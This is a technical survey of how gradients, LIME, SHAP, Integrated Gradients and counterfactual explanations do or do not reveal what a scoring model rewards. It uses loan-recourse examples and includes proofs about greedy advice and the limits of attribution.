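# How reliably feature attribution and counterfactual explanations show what a model rewards

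## What a model rewards, and the explanations meant to show it

Many lenders decide who gets a loan by using a statistical model that turns facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and the number of credit cards, into a score. They refuse applicants whose score falls below a threshold. A refused applicant will usually ask what to change before applying again. If the model only adds up weighted facts, a loan officer can answer from the weights, but many models are far more complex. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student, and even that network has 941 weights.

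Researchers have responded with tools that summarise how a model behaves in one person's case. Feature attribution gives each fact a number meant to show how much it contributed to the score. A counterfactual explanation describes changed facts that would have led to the decision the person wanted. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that the lender would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000. People use both tools to work out what a model rewards. Any model that scores people creates incentives, because some changes raise the score and others leave it unchanged or lower it. But "what should I change?" can mean several things, and an explanation that answers one version of the question may be useless or misleading for another.

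### Reliance, incentives and improvement

The applicant may want to know which features the model relies on. A feature is one of the model's inputs, and the model relies on it if changing it alone changes the output. This question is about the decision function, which maps features to a score, so answering it requires no knowledge of the applicant's life. It is the right question for someone who suspects that a lender's model depends on race or who wants to contest a refusal.

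The applicant may instead want to know which action would raise the score most. A model can rely heavily on age, for example, but no action can lower a person's age. Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*, define the incentivized action as the one that leads to the best final score, given what the person can still do afterwards with the resources left. In their example, someone who wants to raise a credit score before applying for a home loan could spend a month paying down a credit card. That would change the ratio of debt to income and the share of available credit in use, but it would also leave one month less before the application. Finding the incentivized action therefore requires knowing what the person can do and what effects each action has, and the model contains neither piece of information.

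The last possible meaning of "what a model rewards" is which action would improve the real outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as repayment. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which can raise a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay. This is usually called gaming. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that admits visitors based on whether a model predicts they have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms and gets a better prediction, but is as infectious as before. The harm can also fall on the person who follows the incentive. In an example that Shavit and Moses adapt, families in distress both use public welfare more and default more often, so a credit model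 learns to give lower scores to people who use welfare, which gives parents who want a loan a reason to go without food aid.

Whether an action counts as gaming or improvement depends on what causes what, and the decision function contains no information about that. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company whose hiring model gives credit for open-source contributions. If skilled engineers contribute because they are skilled, an applicant who contributes more gets a better score and no more skill. If contributing is how people become skilled, the same applicant improves. The company could be using the identical model in both worlds. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a model $f$ incentivizes as

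$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome, and they count $f$ as incentivizing gaming when $I(f)$ is not positive.

Checking whether a model relies on causes of the outcome or on symptoms of it does not reliably show whether the model rewards improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the model uses only a symptom, but changing the symptom together with its cause takes people less effort than changing the symptom alone. People therefore change both, and the real outcome improves. The term "gaming" also reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system, and König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

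All of this also applies beyond people and loans. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. One can ask whether the reward model relies on an answer's length, which edit would raise the score most, and which edit would make the answer better for its reader.

### Five kinds of explanation

Write $f(x)$ for the score of a person with features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$.

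The oldest and simplest of the five explanations is the gradient, which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed as a way to explain single predictions:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} \right).$$

Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when its feature alone rises a little. A small increase in the feature raises the score if the entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative.

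LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model $g$ to the resulting scores, with the copies nearest to the original counting most:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

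Here $z$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, which shrinks with distance from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. Usually $g$ is a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In the original version, $g$ takes $z'$, a list of ones and zeros that records which components of the input are present, for instance which words of a text remain. Other versions fit $g$ to the raw feature values.

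SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect on average if one knew only the features in the set $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

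The attribution for feature $i$ is the average change in the expected score when that feature is added, where features are added one at a time and the average is over all possible orders. The expected score averages over the features not yet added, and the population used for that average is the baseline.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, usually takes a single reference input $r$ as its baseline, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from $r$ to $x$:

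$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha (x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the attributions of all features sum to the score minus the average score on the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable where the score's numeric value matters, as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit features, because the attributions then account for the whole amount. The gradient uses no baseline and lacks this property.

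The counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues is an input rather than a list of numbers. It is the nearest input $x'$ that would have received the wanted score $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

In practice one solves for $x'$ again and again with a larger and larger $\lambda$, until the score is close enough to the target. "Nearest" depends on the distance $d$, and as a first choice Wachter and colleagues suggest

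$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much that feature varies across the population. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also tends to give answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. The formula has no term for whether the applicant can get from $x$ to $x'$, that is, whether $x'$ lies in the reachable set of inputs attainable by permitted actions.

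### A linear example

Suppose a lender scores people by $f = 3a - 2b$, where $a$ is income and $b$ is debt, both measured from the average applicant. The baseline is the average applicant, at $(0, 0)$. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model whose features vary independently, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its mean. Integrated Gradients gives the same values here because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline.

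| Applicant $(a, b)$ | Score | Gradient | Attribution by SHAP or Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | $(3, -2)$ | $(3, -2)$ |
| $(-1, 1)$ | −5 | $(3, -2)$ | $(-3, -2)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | −2 | $(3, -2)$ | $(0, -2)$ |

For the applicant at $(1, 1)$, the methods seem to agree. The gradient and the attributions are both $(3, -2)$. The nearest input by straight-line distance that scores one point more is $(1\tfrac{3}{13}, \tfrac{11}{13})$, and the step to it is $(3, -2)$ divided by 13. Someone who tried the methods only on this case could easily conclude that they are interchangeable.

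Attributions and gradients differ for the applicant at $(-1, 1)$, who has a low income and high debt. The attribution of income is −3, although earning more would help this applicant exactly as much as the first one. The −3 is correct as an attribution, because the low income lowered the score by three points compared with an average income. An attribution measures how far a feature's present value has moved the score from the baseline, whereas a gradient gives the direction in which to change the features to raise the score. The two matched at $(1, 1)$ only because that applicant is one unit above the baseline on both features.

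Hardly anyone would misread the −3 for income. People already know that lenders like high incomes, so they take it to mean "too low", even though the number doesn't indicate a direction. If the notice showed −3 for "four credit cards", the applicant couldn't tell from common sense whether to open a fifth or close one.

The third row can mislead readers in a different way, because an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income even though the model relies on income more than on anything else. Changing the baseline can mislead them similarly. If the lender compares the applicant at $(1, 1)$ with a richer reference person at $(2, 0)$, the attribution of income changes from 3 to −3, although the model and the applicant are the same.

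Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) remark in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that all the methods they compare recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this is true only if one knows the baseline and divides each attribution by the feature's difference from it. For example, dividing an attribution of −3 by a difference of −1 gives the weight of 3. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot do this, and for the applicant with average income it would mean dividing zero by zero.

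LIME can produce either kind of number, so the method's name alone does not tell a reader which one a report shows. When LIME is fitted to raw values near the applicant, it recovers the weights 3 and −2 for any applicant, apart from some shrinkage from the penalty. In the version that treats each feature as present or absent, with "absent" meaning a value of zero, the weight for income is the difference in the model's output between this income and the average one, which is −3 at $(-1, 1)$.

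The counterfactual changes features in the right direction for every applicant in the table, but the changes it recommends depend on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, the applicant at $(1, 1)$ needs a bit more income and a bit less debt. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, only one feature changes. If income and debt vary equally across the population, the nearest input is $(1\tfrac{1}{3}, 1)$, and the advice is to earn more. If debt varies twice as much as income, the nearest input is $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, and the advice is to owe less. Either way, the explanation omits a feature the model relies on. Wachter and colleagues warn about this in connection with discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but the decision may still have depended on race if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

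### Where the near agreement breaks

On a linear model, then, a careful reader who knows the baseline and the distance can manage the differences. Three complications make this much harder.

Most models of interest are not linear, so the gradient varies with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full 1 to $x$. They consider the zero a defect, because $x$ is plainly responsible for the score. But zero is the right answer for an applicant who wonders whether to raise $x$ further. A zero gradient can be misleading for a random forest, though. The forest averages many decision trees, so its output moves in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when a modest change in an applicant's inputs would change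 the score.

In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, two methods that both satisfy completeness give different results. Suppose the score is the lower of two ratings, say for income and savings, with a baseline of zero for both. An applicant has 1 for income and 3 for savings, so the score is 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to income, because income is always the lower rating along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because whichever rating is added last raises the score from 0 to 1, and each is added last in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The even split is defensible as an account of what the score relies on, since the score would drop if savings fell below 1. But it is poor advice, because an applicant who responded by saving more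 would gain nothing.

Linked features are a problem even for a linear model. The gradient describes a change to one feature with the others held fixed, and Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual also keeps all other variables constant. Real actions usually change several features at once. Suppose the applicant can raise income by one unit only by borrowing two, perhaps to buy a car for a better job. Under $f = 3a - 2b$, the score then changes by $3 - 4 = -1$, even though the gradient entry for income is still 3.

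Avasarala and colleagues put this in general form. Let $w$ be the weights of a linear model, $G$ a matrix that records how a deliberate change to one feature spreads to the others, and $C$ a matrix of costs, with the cost of an action growing as the square of its size. The action with the best balance of score against cost is then proportional to

$$C^{-1} G\, w.$$

The gradient is $w$ alone. It gives the right direction when features do not affect one another and all changes are equally hard to make. Otherwise, it is right only by luck. $G$ describes the world, so nobody can get it by inspecting the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats a causal model as necessary for estimating what an applicant's actions will do.

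Linked features also affect SHAP through the meaning of "the score one would expect if one knew only these features". Suppose a lender's file holds each applicant's income twice, as an annual and a monthly figure, and the model uses only the annual one, with a weight of 3. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, knowing the monthly figure is as good as knowing the annual one under Lundberg and Lee's definition, so SHAP divides the 3 points equally and gives 1.5 to a feature that the model ignores. If SHAP instead fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, the annual figure gets 3 and the monthly figure gets 0. Bilodeau and colleagues note that this version is more common in practice. It reflects the model's reliance on each feature more closely, but it involves scoring imaginary applicants whose annual and monthly incomes contradict each other.

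The best direction to move can also depend on how much time a person has. Shavit and Moses, who model the applicant's situation as a step-by-step decision process, give an example in which the score has a lower peak nearby on the left and a higher peak further away on the right, beyond a dip. Each step uses one unit of time or money, and only the final position counts. A person with two units or fewer should go left, while a person with three or more should go right and accept a worse score on the way. Both start at the same point under the same model, so they have the same gradient, the same attributions and, for any given target score, the same nearest counterfactual. None of the five formulas has a term for how much time is left.

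## Proofs about following the gradient

In the two-peak example of Shavit and Moses, the best direction depends on how many steps a person can still take. They prove that no advice that ignores a person's remaining time or money can be best at every budget, unless the score has a rather special shape. Their proof uses a precise model from planning theory of what a person can do and what each action leads to.

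### A person's choices as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of someone who makes a series of choices, where each choice changes the situation in which they make the next one. The state $s$ contains everything about the person that affects what can happen next. In the earlier home-loan example, it includes the features $x(s)$ that the lender scores, and also facts that the lender may never see, such as the months left before the application. An action $a$ is something the person can choose to do, like a month of card repayments. The transition model $T(s, a)$ gives the probability of each state that could come next. The process ends when the time or money runs out, and the reward is the score at that moment:

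$$R(s) = \begin{cases} f(x(s)) & \text{if } s \text{ is an end state} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because the reward is zero until the end, a temporary fall in the score costs nothing.

The transition model can be as complicated as the situation requires. The order of actions can matter, since studying for an exam may have a different effect before a good night's sleep than after one. Opening another credit card may raise a person's credit score at first but lower it later, if having the card makes them more likely to run up debt. Shavit and Moses suggest that the state could even include the person's commitment to the plan, which some actions would reduce.

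A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and here it serves as advice. Let $V(s)$ be the best final score that the person can expect from state $s$ if they choose well from then on. At an end state, $V(s)$ is just the score. Everywhere else,

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\bigl[V(s')\bigr],$$

and the incentivized action is the one that achieves this maximum:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

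Greedy advice instead picks the action with the best score immediately afterwards:

$$a_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\bigl[f(x(s'))\bigr].$$

The two formulas differ only in that one uses $V$ and the other uses $f$. If a person can change every feature freely by tiny amounts, and the budget limits only the straight-line length of a move, the greedy action is a small step along the gradient.

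### Seven positions on a line

Suppose the model uses one feature, which takes whole values from −3 to 3, and the person starts at 0. Each step uses one unit of the budget and either moves the person one place left or right or leaves them where they are. The first row of the table gives the score at each position. Every later row gives $V$, the best final score available from that position with the stated number of steps left. Each entry in these rows is the largest of the entry directly above it and that entry's left and right neighbours.

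| Steps left | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the score) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With one step, the person should go left and finish with a score of 5. With two, they should go left twice and finish with 6. With three, they should go right, because although the first step lowers their score from 3 to 2, the third brings it to 9.

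Greedy advice sends the person left however many steps they have. They reach −2, where both neighbouring positions score less, and stay there with a score of 6 even if they have a hundred steps remaining. A single greedy step can make the better outcome unreachable. Someone who starts with three steps and uses the first to go left is then four places from the 9 with only two steps remaining.

Always heading for the highest peak would be bad advice too. A person who can take only two steps and goes right ends up with 4, when they could have had 6.

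### Why advice that ignores the budget must be greedy

Shavit and Moses prove (Theorem 1) that if some policy is optimal regardless of how many resources remain, it must be equivalent to the greedy policy. Such a policy must be optimal for a person with one step left. That person's final score is the score right after the step, so their best action is the greedy one by definition. The policy gives the same advice however many steps are left, so its advice is always greedy. For continuous movement, the same argument works with a remaining budget that shrinks towards zero.

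This proof holds even if actions have random results, change several features at once or depend on what the person did earlier, as long as each action takes the same effort.

Greedy advice can therefore be optimal at every budget only if it leads to the highest score from every starting point. Any lower peak where a person could get stuck, like the one at −2, rules this out. By Theorem 1, no other advice that ignores the budget can be optimal at every budget either. So for a model with such a peak, any method that uses only the model and the applicant's features will give some applicants the wrong advice.

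Shavit and Moses show that greedy steps can lead to a worse result than planning, even when the score has no lower peaks. Their example is a grid of two features on which the score is monotonic, meaning that raising either feature never lowers it. A person starts in the lowest corner and moves one square at a time. Every greedy step improves the score, but after six steps the greedy route has led to a much worse result than the planned one.

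They present this case as a picture, but a formula with the same property is easy to check by hand. Let $f = 2a + b^2$, let both features start at 0, and let each step add 1 to either of them. For example, $b$ could be the number of courses completed towards a qualification, where each course is worth more than the last. Raising $a$ gains 2 points and the first unit of $b$ gains only 1, so the greedy choice is $a$. The same is true at every later step, because $b$ is still 0. The greedy choice is best over one step and ties with raising $b$ over two, but after four steps it scores 8, while four steps on $b$ would have scored 16.

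### Straight paths, and a theorem with two versions

Theorem 2 concerns a person who can move in any direction, with a budget that limits the total distance travelled. In the main text, Shavit and Moses state that greedy advice is optimal *if* all gradient paths, the routes a person traces by always moving along the gradient, are straight wherever the gradient is not zero. In the appendix, they instead state and prove that greedy advice is optimal *only if* these paths are straight. The "if" version in the main text is false.

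The proof starts from a point where the gradient is not zero and considers two cases. In the first, the score has a highest value, and the person has exactly enough budget to reach the nearest point with that value. Only a straight line reaches it, since any detour would use up the budget too early. In the second, the score has no highest value. If greedy advice is optimal, there are no local peaks to get stuck on, so the best point within reach lies at the limit of the budget, and again only a straight line reaches it. The optimal route is straight in both cases, so a gradient path that bends cannot be optimal.

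The score $2a + b^2$ has gradient $(2, 2b)$. A person who follows it from $b = \tfrac{1}{2}$ moves mostly in the direction of $a$ at first, then turns towards $b$ as $b$ grows. Because the path bends, greedy advice must fail at some budget, even though the score is monotonic and has no peaks.

The line example disproves the "if" version. If we draw a smooth curve through the seven scores, every gradient path is straight because the person can only move along a line. Greedy advice still takes the person from 0 to the lower peak, so straight paths, though necessary, are not sufficient.

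For scores whose gradient is never zero, the appendix has a corollary that does work in both directions. Gradient-following is then optimal exactly when the gradient points in the same direction everywhere and has the same length at all points on any plane perpendicular to that direction. This means that the score has the form

$$f(x) = h(w \cdot x),$$

where $w \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the features and $h$ is an increasing function. The published proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that two lines which are not parallel must meet, and with three or more features they can miss each other. The conclusion still holds for smooth scores by a different argument: if all the paths are straight, one can rescale the score so that its gradient has length 1 everywhere, and only linear functions have that property over the whole space.

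Linear regression has this form with $h(z) = z$, and logistic regression has it with $h(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. We can also show directly that they are safe. A move $\delta$ of length at most $r$ changes the weighted sum by $w \cdot \delta$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $w$ and has length $r$. Since $h$ is increasing, this move also gives the highest score. The gradient points along $w$ from every starting point, so following it is optimal at every budget. In logistic regression, the gradient gets very short when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, but its direction stays the same.

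### How much the theorems establish

A result that is "not optimal" can fall far short of the best one or nearly match it, and the theorems don't measure the gap. On the smooth hill $f = -a^2 - 4b^2$, which has a single peak at $(0, 0)$, a person at $(2, 1)$ has a score of −8 and just enough budget to walk straight to the top. The gradient paths on this hill bend, so Theorem 2 applies. But someone who keeps following the gradient runs out of budget at a score of about −0.04, after making more than 99% of the possible gain. The large losses in the earlier examples came from a lower peak and from a payoff that grows with effort.

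Following the gradient is nearly optimal for small moves on any smooth score, provided the gradient isn't zero at the start. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a straight move of length $r$ along it ends within $L r^2$ of the best score in reach. The gain is roughly proportional to $r$, so the shortfall becomes negligible by comparison as $r$ shrinks. For the score $2a + b^2$, if the person can move in any direction from $(0, 0)$, following the gradient is optimal up to a distance of 1. Beyond that it falls short by $(r - 1)^2$. How small the move has to be depends on how sharply the model curves, which an applicant can't see from the gradient.

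The theorems also assume that a person gets new advice after every small step. A refused applicant is more likely to get one explanation and act on it for months, which can work much less well than repeated advice. On the smooth hill above, the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(-4, -8)$. A person who uses the whole budget walking in that direction crosses the ridge and ends at $(1, -1)$ with a score of −5. Repeated advice would have taken them almost to the top.

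The positive result for linear and logistic regression assumes that features can change independently. Real features are often linked, and the gradient of a linear score can then point the wrong way, as in the earlier case of an applicant who can earn more only by borrowing. Greedy advice on a linear score can also miss steps that help only later. For example, a greedy adviser will never recommend a training course that has no effect on the score but makes a better-paid job available.

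The theorems also don't directly cover SHAP. Shavit and Moses present their result as a problem for local approximations in general, but they define and analyse only greedy advice and the gradient. Getting advice from SHAP values requires a rule for turning them into actions, such as "change the feature with the most negative value". If the rule ignores the budget, Theorem 1 applies to the resulting advice, which can be optimal at every budget only if it always matches the greedy choice. Bilodeau and colleagues have an impossibility theorem on the separate question of whether attributions can identify the greedy choice.

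Random forests are also partly outside the theory. Theorem 2 can't be used where the gradient is zero, but Theorem 1 still applies to an adviser who tries each action and compares the scores.

### Searching over sequences of actions

Planning is the alternative to following the gradient. Shavit and Moses search over sequences of actions, exhaustively or by sampling possible futures, which requires only the ability to query the model. They tried this on crime-risk and credit scores.

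*Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions* (Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi, 2019) fixes the wanted decision and looks for the easiest sequence of actions that obtains it, rather than fixing a budget and maximising the score. This probably suits a loan applicant better, since applicants mostly care about getting over the threshold. On the line above, someone who needs a score of 5 should take one step left, and someone who needs 7 should take three steps right. Each action has a difficulty, which can differ between people, and a precondition, such as being over 21 to rent a car. The algorithm extends a sequence one action at a time, then uses numerical optimisation to tune the amounts, such as how much to save. The tuning requires a differentiable model and isn't guaranteed to find the easiest answer.

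Ramakrishnan and colleagues searched sequences of up to four actions and found a solution for all 100 applicants they tried on a German credit dataset, for 90 of 100 people on a census income dataset, and for 62 of 100 on mortgage data from Fannie Mae, where the network was much deeper. A failure may mean that no solution exists or that the search missed one. They also compared ways of choosing the next sequence to try. Trying the shortest sequences first worked well when the best answer had one or two actions, but it lost its advantage when the best answer was longer. In those cases, it worked better to use the results of the optimisation so far, or to try actions that alter the features with the largest gradients. The gradient is therefore useful to a planner even where it would be bad advice for a person, because a planner can discard a sequence that turns out badly.

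A planner's usefulness is limited by its list of actions. For example, one sequence that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for a mortgage applicant begins with raising the credit score by 17 points, which the applicant would need further advice to achieve.

A second concurrent method, presented by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, trains a generative model, which learns to produce realistic applicants from a short list of hidden variables. It then takes gradient steps in those variables until the decision changes. Shavit and Moses describe the method as finding a sequence of actions, but these are steps in the computation, and Joshi and colleagues state that the algorithm does not tell a consumer in which order to make the changes. The method is still a local search, in variables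 chosen to keep the results realistic. The results are not always realistic, since in one of the paper's credit examples the recommended profile has a most recent bill of about 2,060, which is higher than its maximum bill over the last six months, about 1,549.

Later planners explicitly account for the order of changes. In an example from *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021), a person can get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. Becoming a developer takes less effort after the other two changes, so the total effort depends on the order. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) starts from a counterfactual and plans a route to it under causal rules, while *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) picks the counterfactual with the shortest route.

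People may also stop partway and ask again, which is closer to the repeated advice in the theorems. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that this never increases the total effort if the lender always computes the exact nearest counterfactual, at least for distances that add up the changes in each feature. In that case, the person gets the same target each time. But many methods approximate the nearest counterfactual by following a gradient, and then a person can end up back where they started. In Zhou's example, a mortgage model approves applicants with \$10,000 in savings and \$1,000 of debt, and also those with \$40,000 and \$4,000. The method tells an applicant with \$20,000 and \$2,000 to aim for the higher pair. When they get halfway, to \$30,000 and \$3,000, the method directs them to the lower pair, and going halfway there returns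 them to \$20,000 and \$2,000.

This is a constructed case, and Zhou's experiments with random forests gave milder results. Most people who completed at least 30% of the recommended change each time were eventually approved. On the census income data, partial steps raised the total effort by up to 80% in some setups. On the German credit data, they often reduced it, because the recommended targets were further past the threshold than necessary.

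One recommendation also can't suit everyone because outcomes depend partly on chance, and people differ in how much risk they accept. *SafeAR* (Wu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant whose nearest counterfactual differs in one feature, owning a house. The applicant has a 30% chance of buying one each month, so this takes 3.3 months on average. Changing jobs takes 1.5 months on average but carries a 10% risk of unemployment. Part-time education followed by saving takes 2.2 months on average, with little risk of a much longer delay. A planner that uses only averages, as in the formula for the incentivized action above, would recommend the new job. Wu and colleagues instead value a plan at $\mu - \beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ is its average reward (costs count as negative rewards), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is how much the person dislikes risk. They work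 backwards from the last step, as in the table for the line, though with $\beta > 0$ this no longer guarantees the best plan.

Small errors also add up over a long plan. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) simulated people who carry out each step slightly wrong. On the census income data, 68% of attempts to follow a counterfactual computed by Wachter and colleagues' method ended in another refusal. An earlier planner that accounts for the order of actions failed 51% of the time, and a planner that Xuan and colleagues designed to allow for accumulated errors failed 4% of the time. On the German credit data, their planner still failed 23% of the time, and its extra safety meant that it found a plan for only 71% of applicants. These rates depend on an assumed distribution of errors, and real applicants might be more or less careful.

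All these planners need a transition model, and recent work has mostly been about how that model can be wrong. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that advice can stop working while the person acts on it if there are trends in the data, and that forecasting from historical data only partly solves the problem. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a person who applies again does so under partly different hidden conditions, and they develop ways to estimate the effect of an action from records of the same people before and after it. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) notes that if a lender has a fixed number of loans and advises everyone it refuses, the advice increases competition and so raises the threshold, even though the scoring function stays the same.

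## Proofs about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a broad range of models, no way of interpreting SHAP or Integrated Gradients attributions is guaranteed to predict how the score responds to a small change in a feature better than guessing would. Advice based on these attributions may therefore get even the next small step wrong. Greedy advice gets that step right, though it can fail over many steps.

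### Attributions as evidence in a test

The proofs frame the problem as a statistical test. Someone has a yes-or-no question about a model and has to answer it from the attributions for one input. An applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. This is a question about recourse, the actions that would get the applicant the decision they want. An auditor may ask whether the score ignores a feature such as postcode, because a model that responds to it may have learned a spurious pattern from its training data. Both questions are about what the model does in some neighbourhood of the input.

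Let $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ be the list of attributions for model $f$ at input $x$ with baseline $\mu$. A rule $h$ turns this list into an answer. The rule may involve chance, so $h(\Phi)$ is the probability that it answers "yes". Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ contain the models for which "yes" is correct, and $\mathcal{F}_0$ those for which "no" is correct. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are

$$\text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x)), \qquad \text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))\bigr].$$

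Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct "yes" on any model in $\mathcal{F}_1$, and specificity is its lowest chance of a correct "no" on any model in $\mathcal{F}_0$. In medicine, these terms refer to averages over patients, but here poor performance on a single model is enough to make either value low.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any guess of this sort gives a total of exactly 1. Theorem 3.3 is that if the attribution method is complete and linear, then every rule $h$ satisfies

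$$\text{Sens}(h) + \text{Spec}(h) \le 1.$$

The rule can take any form and can use the values of $x$ and the baseline. So dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline, which worked for linear models, does not help here.

Completeness, as before, fixes what the attributions sum to. Linearity is a condition on models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. In such a model, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties leave no freedom:

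$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr].$$

The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this, since a few extra bends in the function are enough. Second, the baseline must have some chance of falling outside the neighbourhood in question. A black reference image satisfies this for almost any photograph. A baseline of typical applicants also satisfies it when the applicant being explained isn't surrounded by near-copies.

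The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features independently, because both are complete and linear. It doesn't cover the version of SHAP that gave half the credit to an unused monthly income figure in the earlier example, because that version isn't linear in this sense. It also doesn't cover the gradient or LIME, which are not complete in general.

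### Opposite models with the same attribution

The proof uses two models with identical attributions but opposite answers to the question. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with an example that needs only one feature, where the input is $x = 0.1$ and the baseline is distributed uniformly from −1 to 1.

Let one model be $f(z) = z$ and the other be $g(z) = -z - 0.8$ for $z$ between −1 and −0.5, and $g(z) = -z$ elsewhere. A quarter of the baseline lies in that range, so subtracting 0.8 there lowers the average of $g$ by $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$.

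| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $x = 0.1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average score on the baseline | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attribution | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slope at $x = 0.1$ | 1 | −1 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so every complete method gives 0.1 for both models. But a person with model $f$ should raise the feature, and a person with model $g$ should lower it. A rule based on the attribution alone must answer "raise" with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It is therefore right about $f$ with probability $q$ and right about $g$ with probability $1 - q$, and these probabilities sum to 1.

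Knowing the score at $x$ as well as the attribution would not help. Adding 0.2 to $g$ everywhere makes the two scores at $x$ equal, and it leaves the attribution unchanged because the average of $g$ also rises by 0.2.

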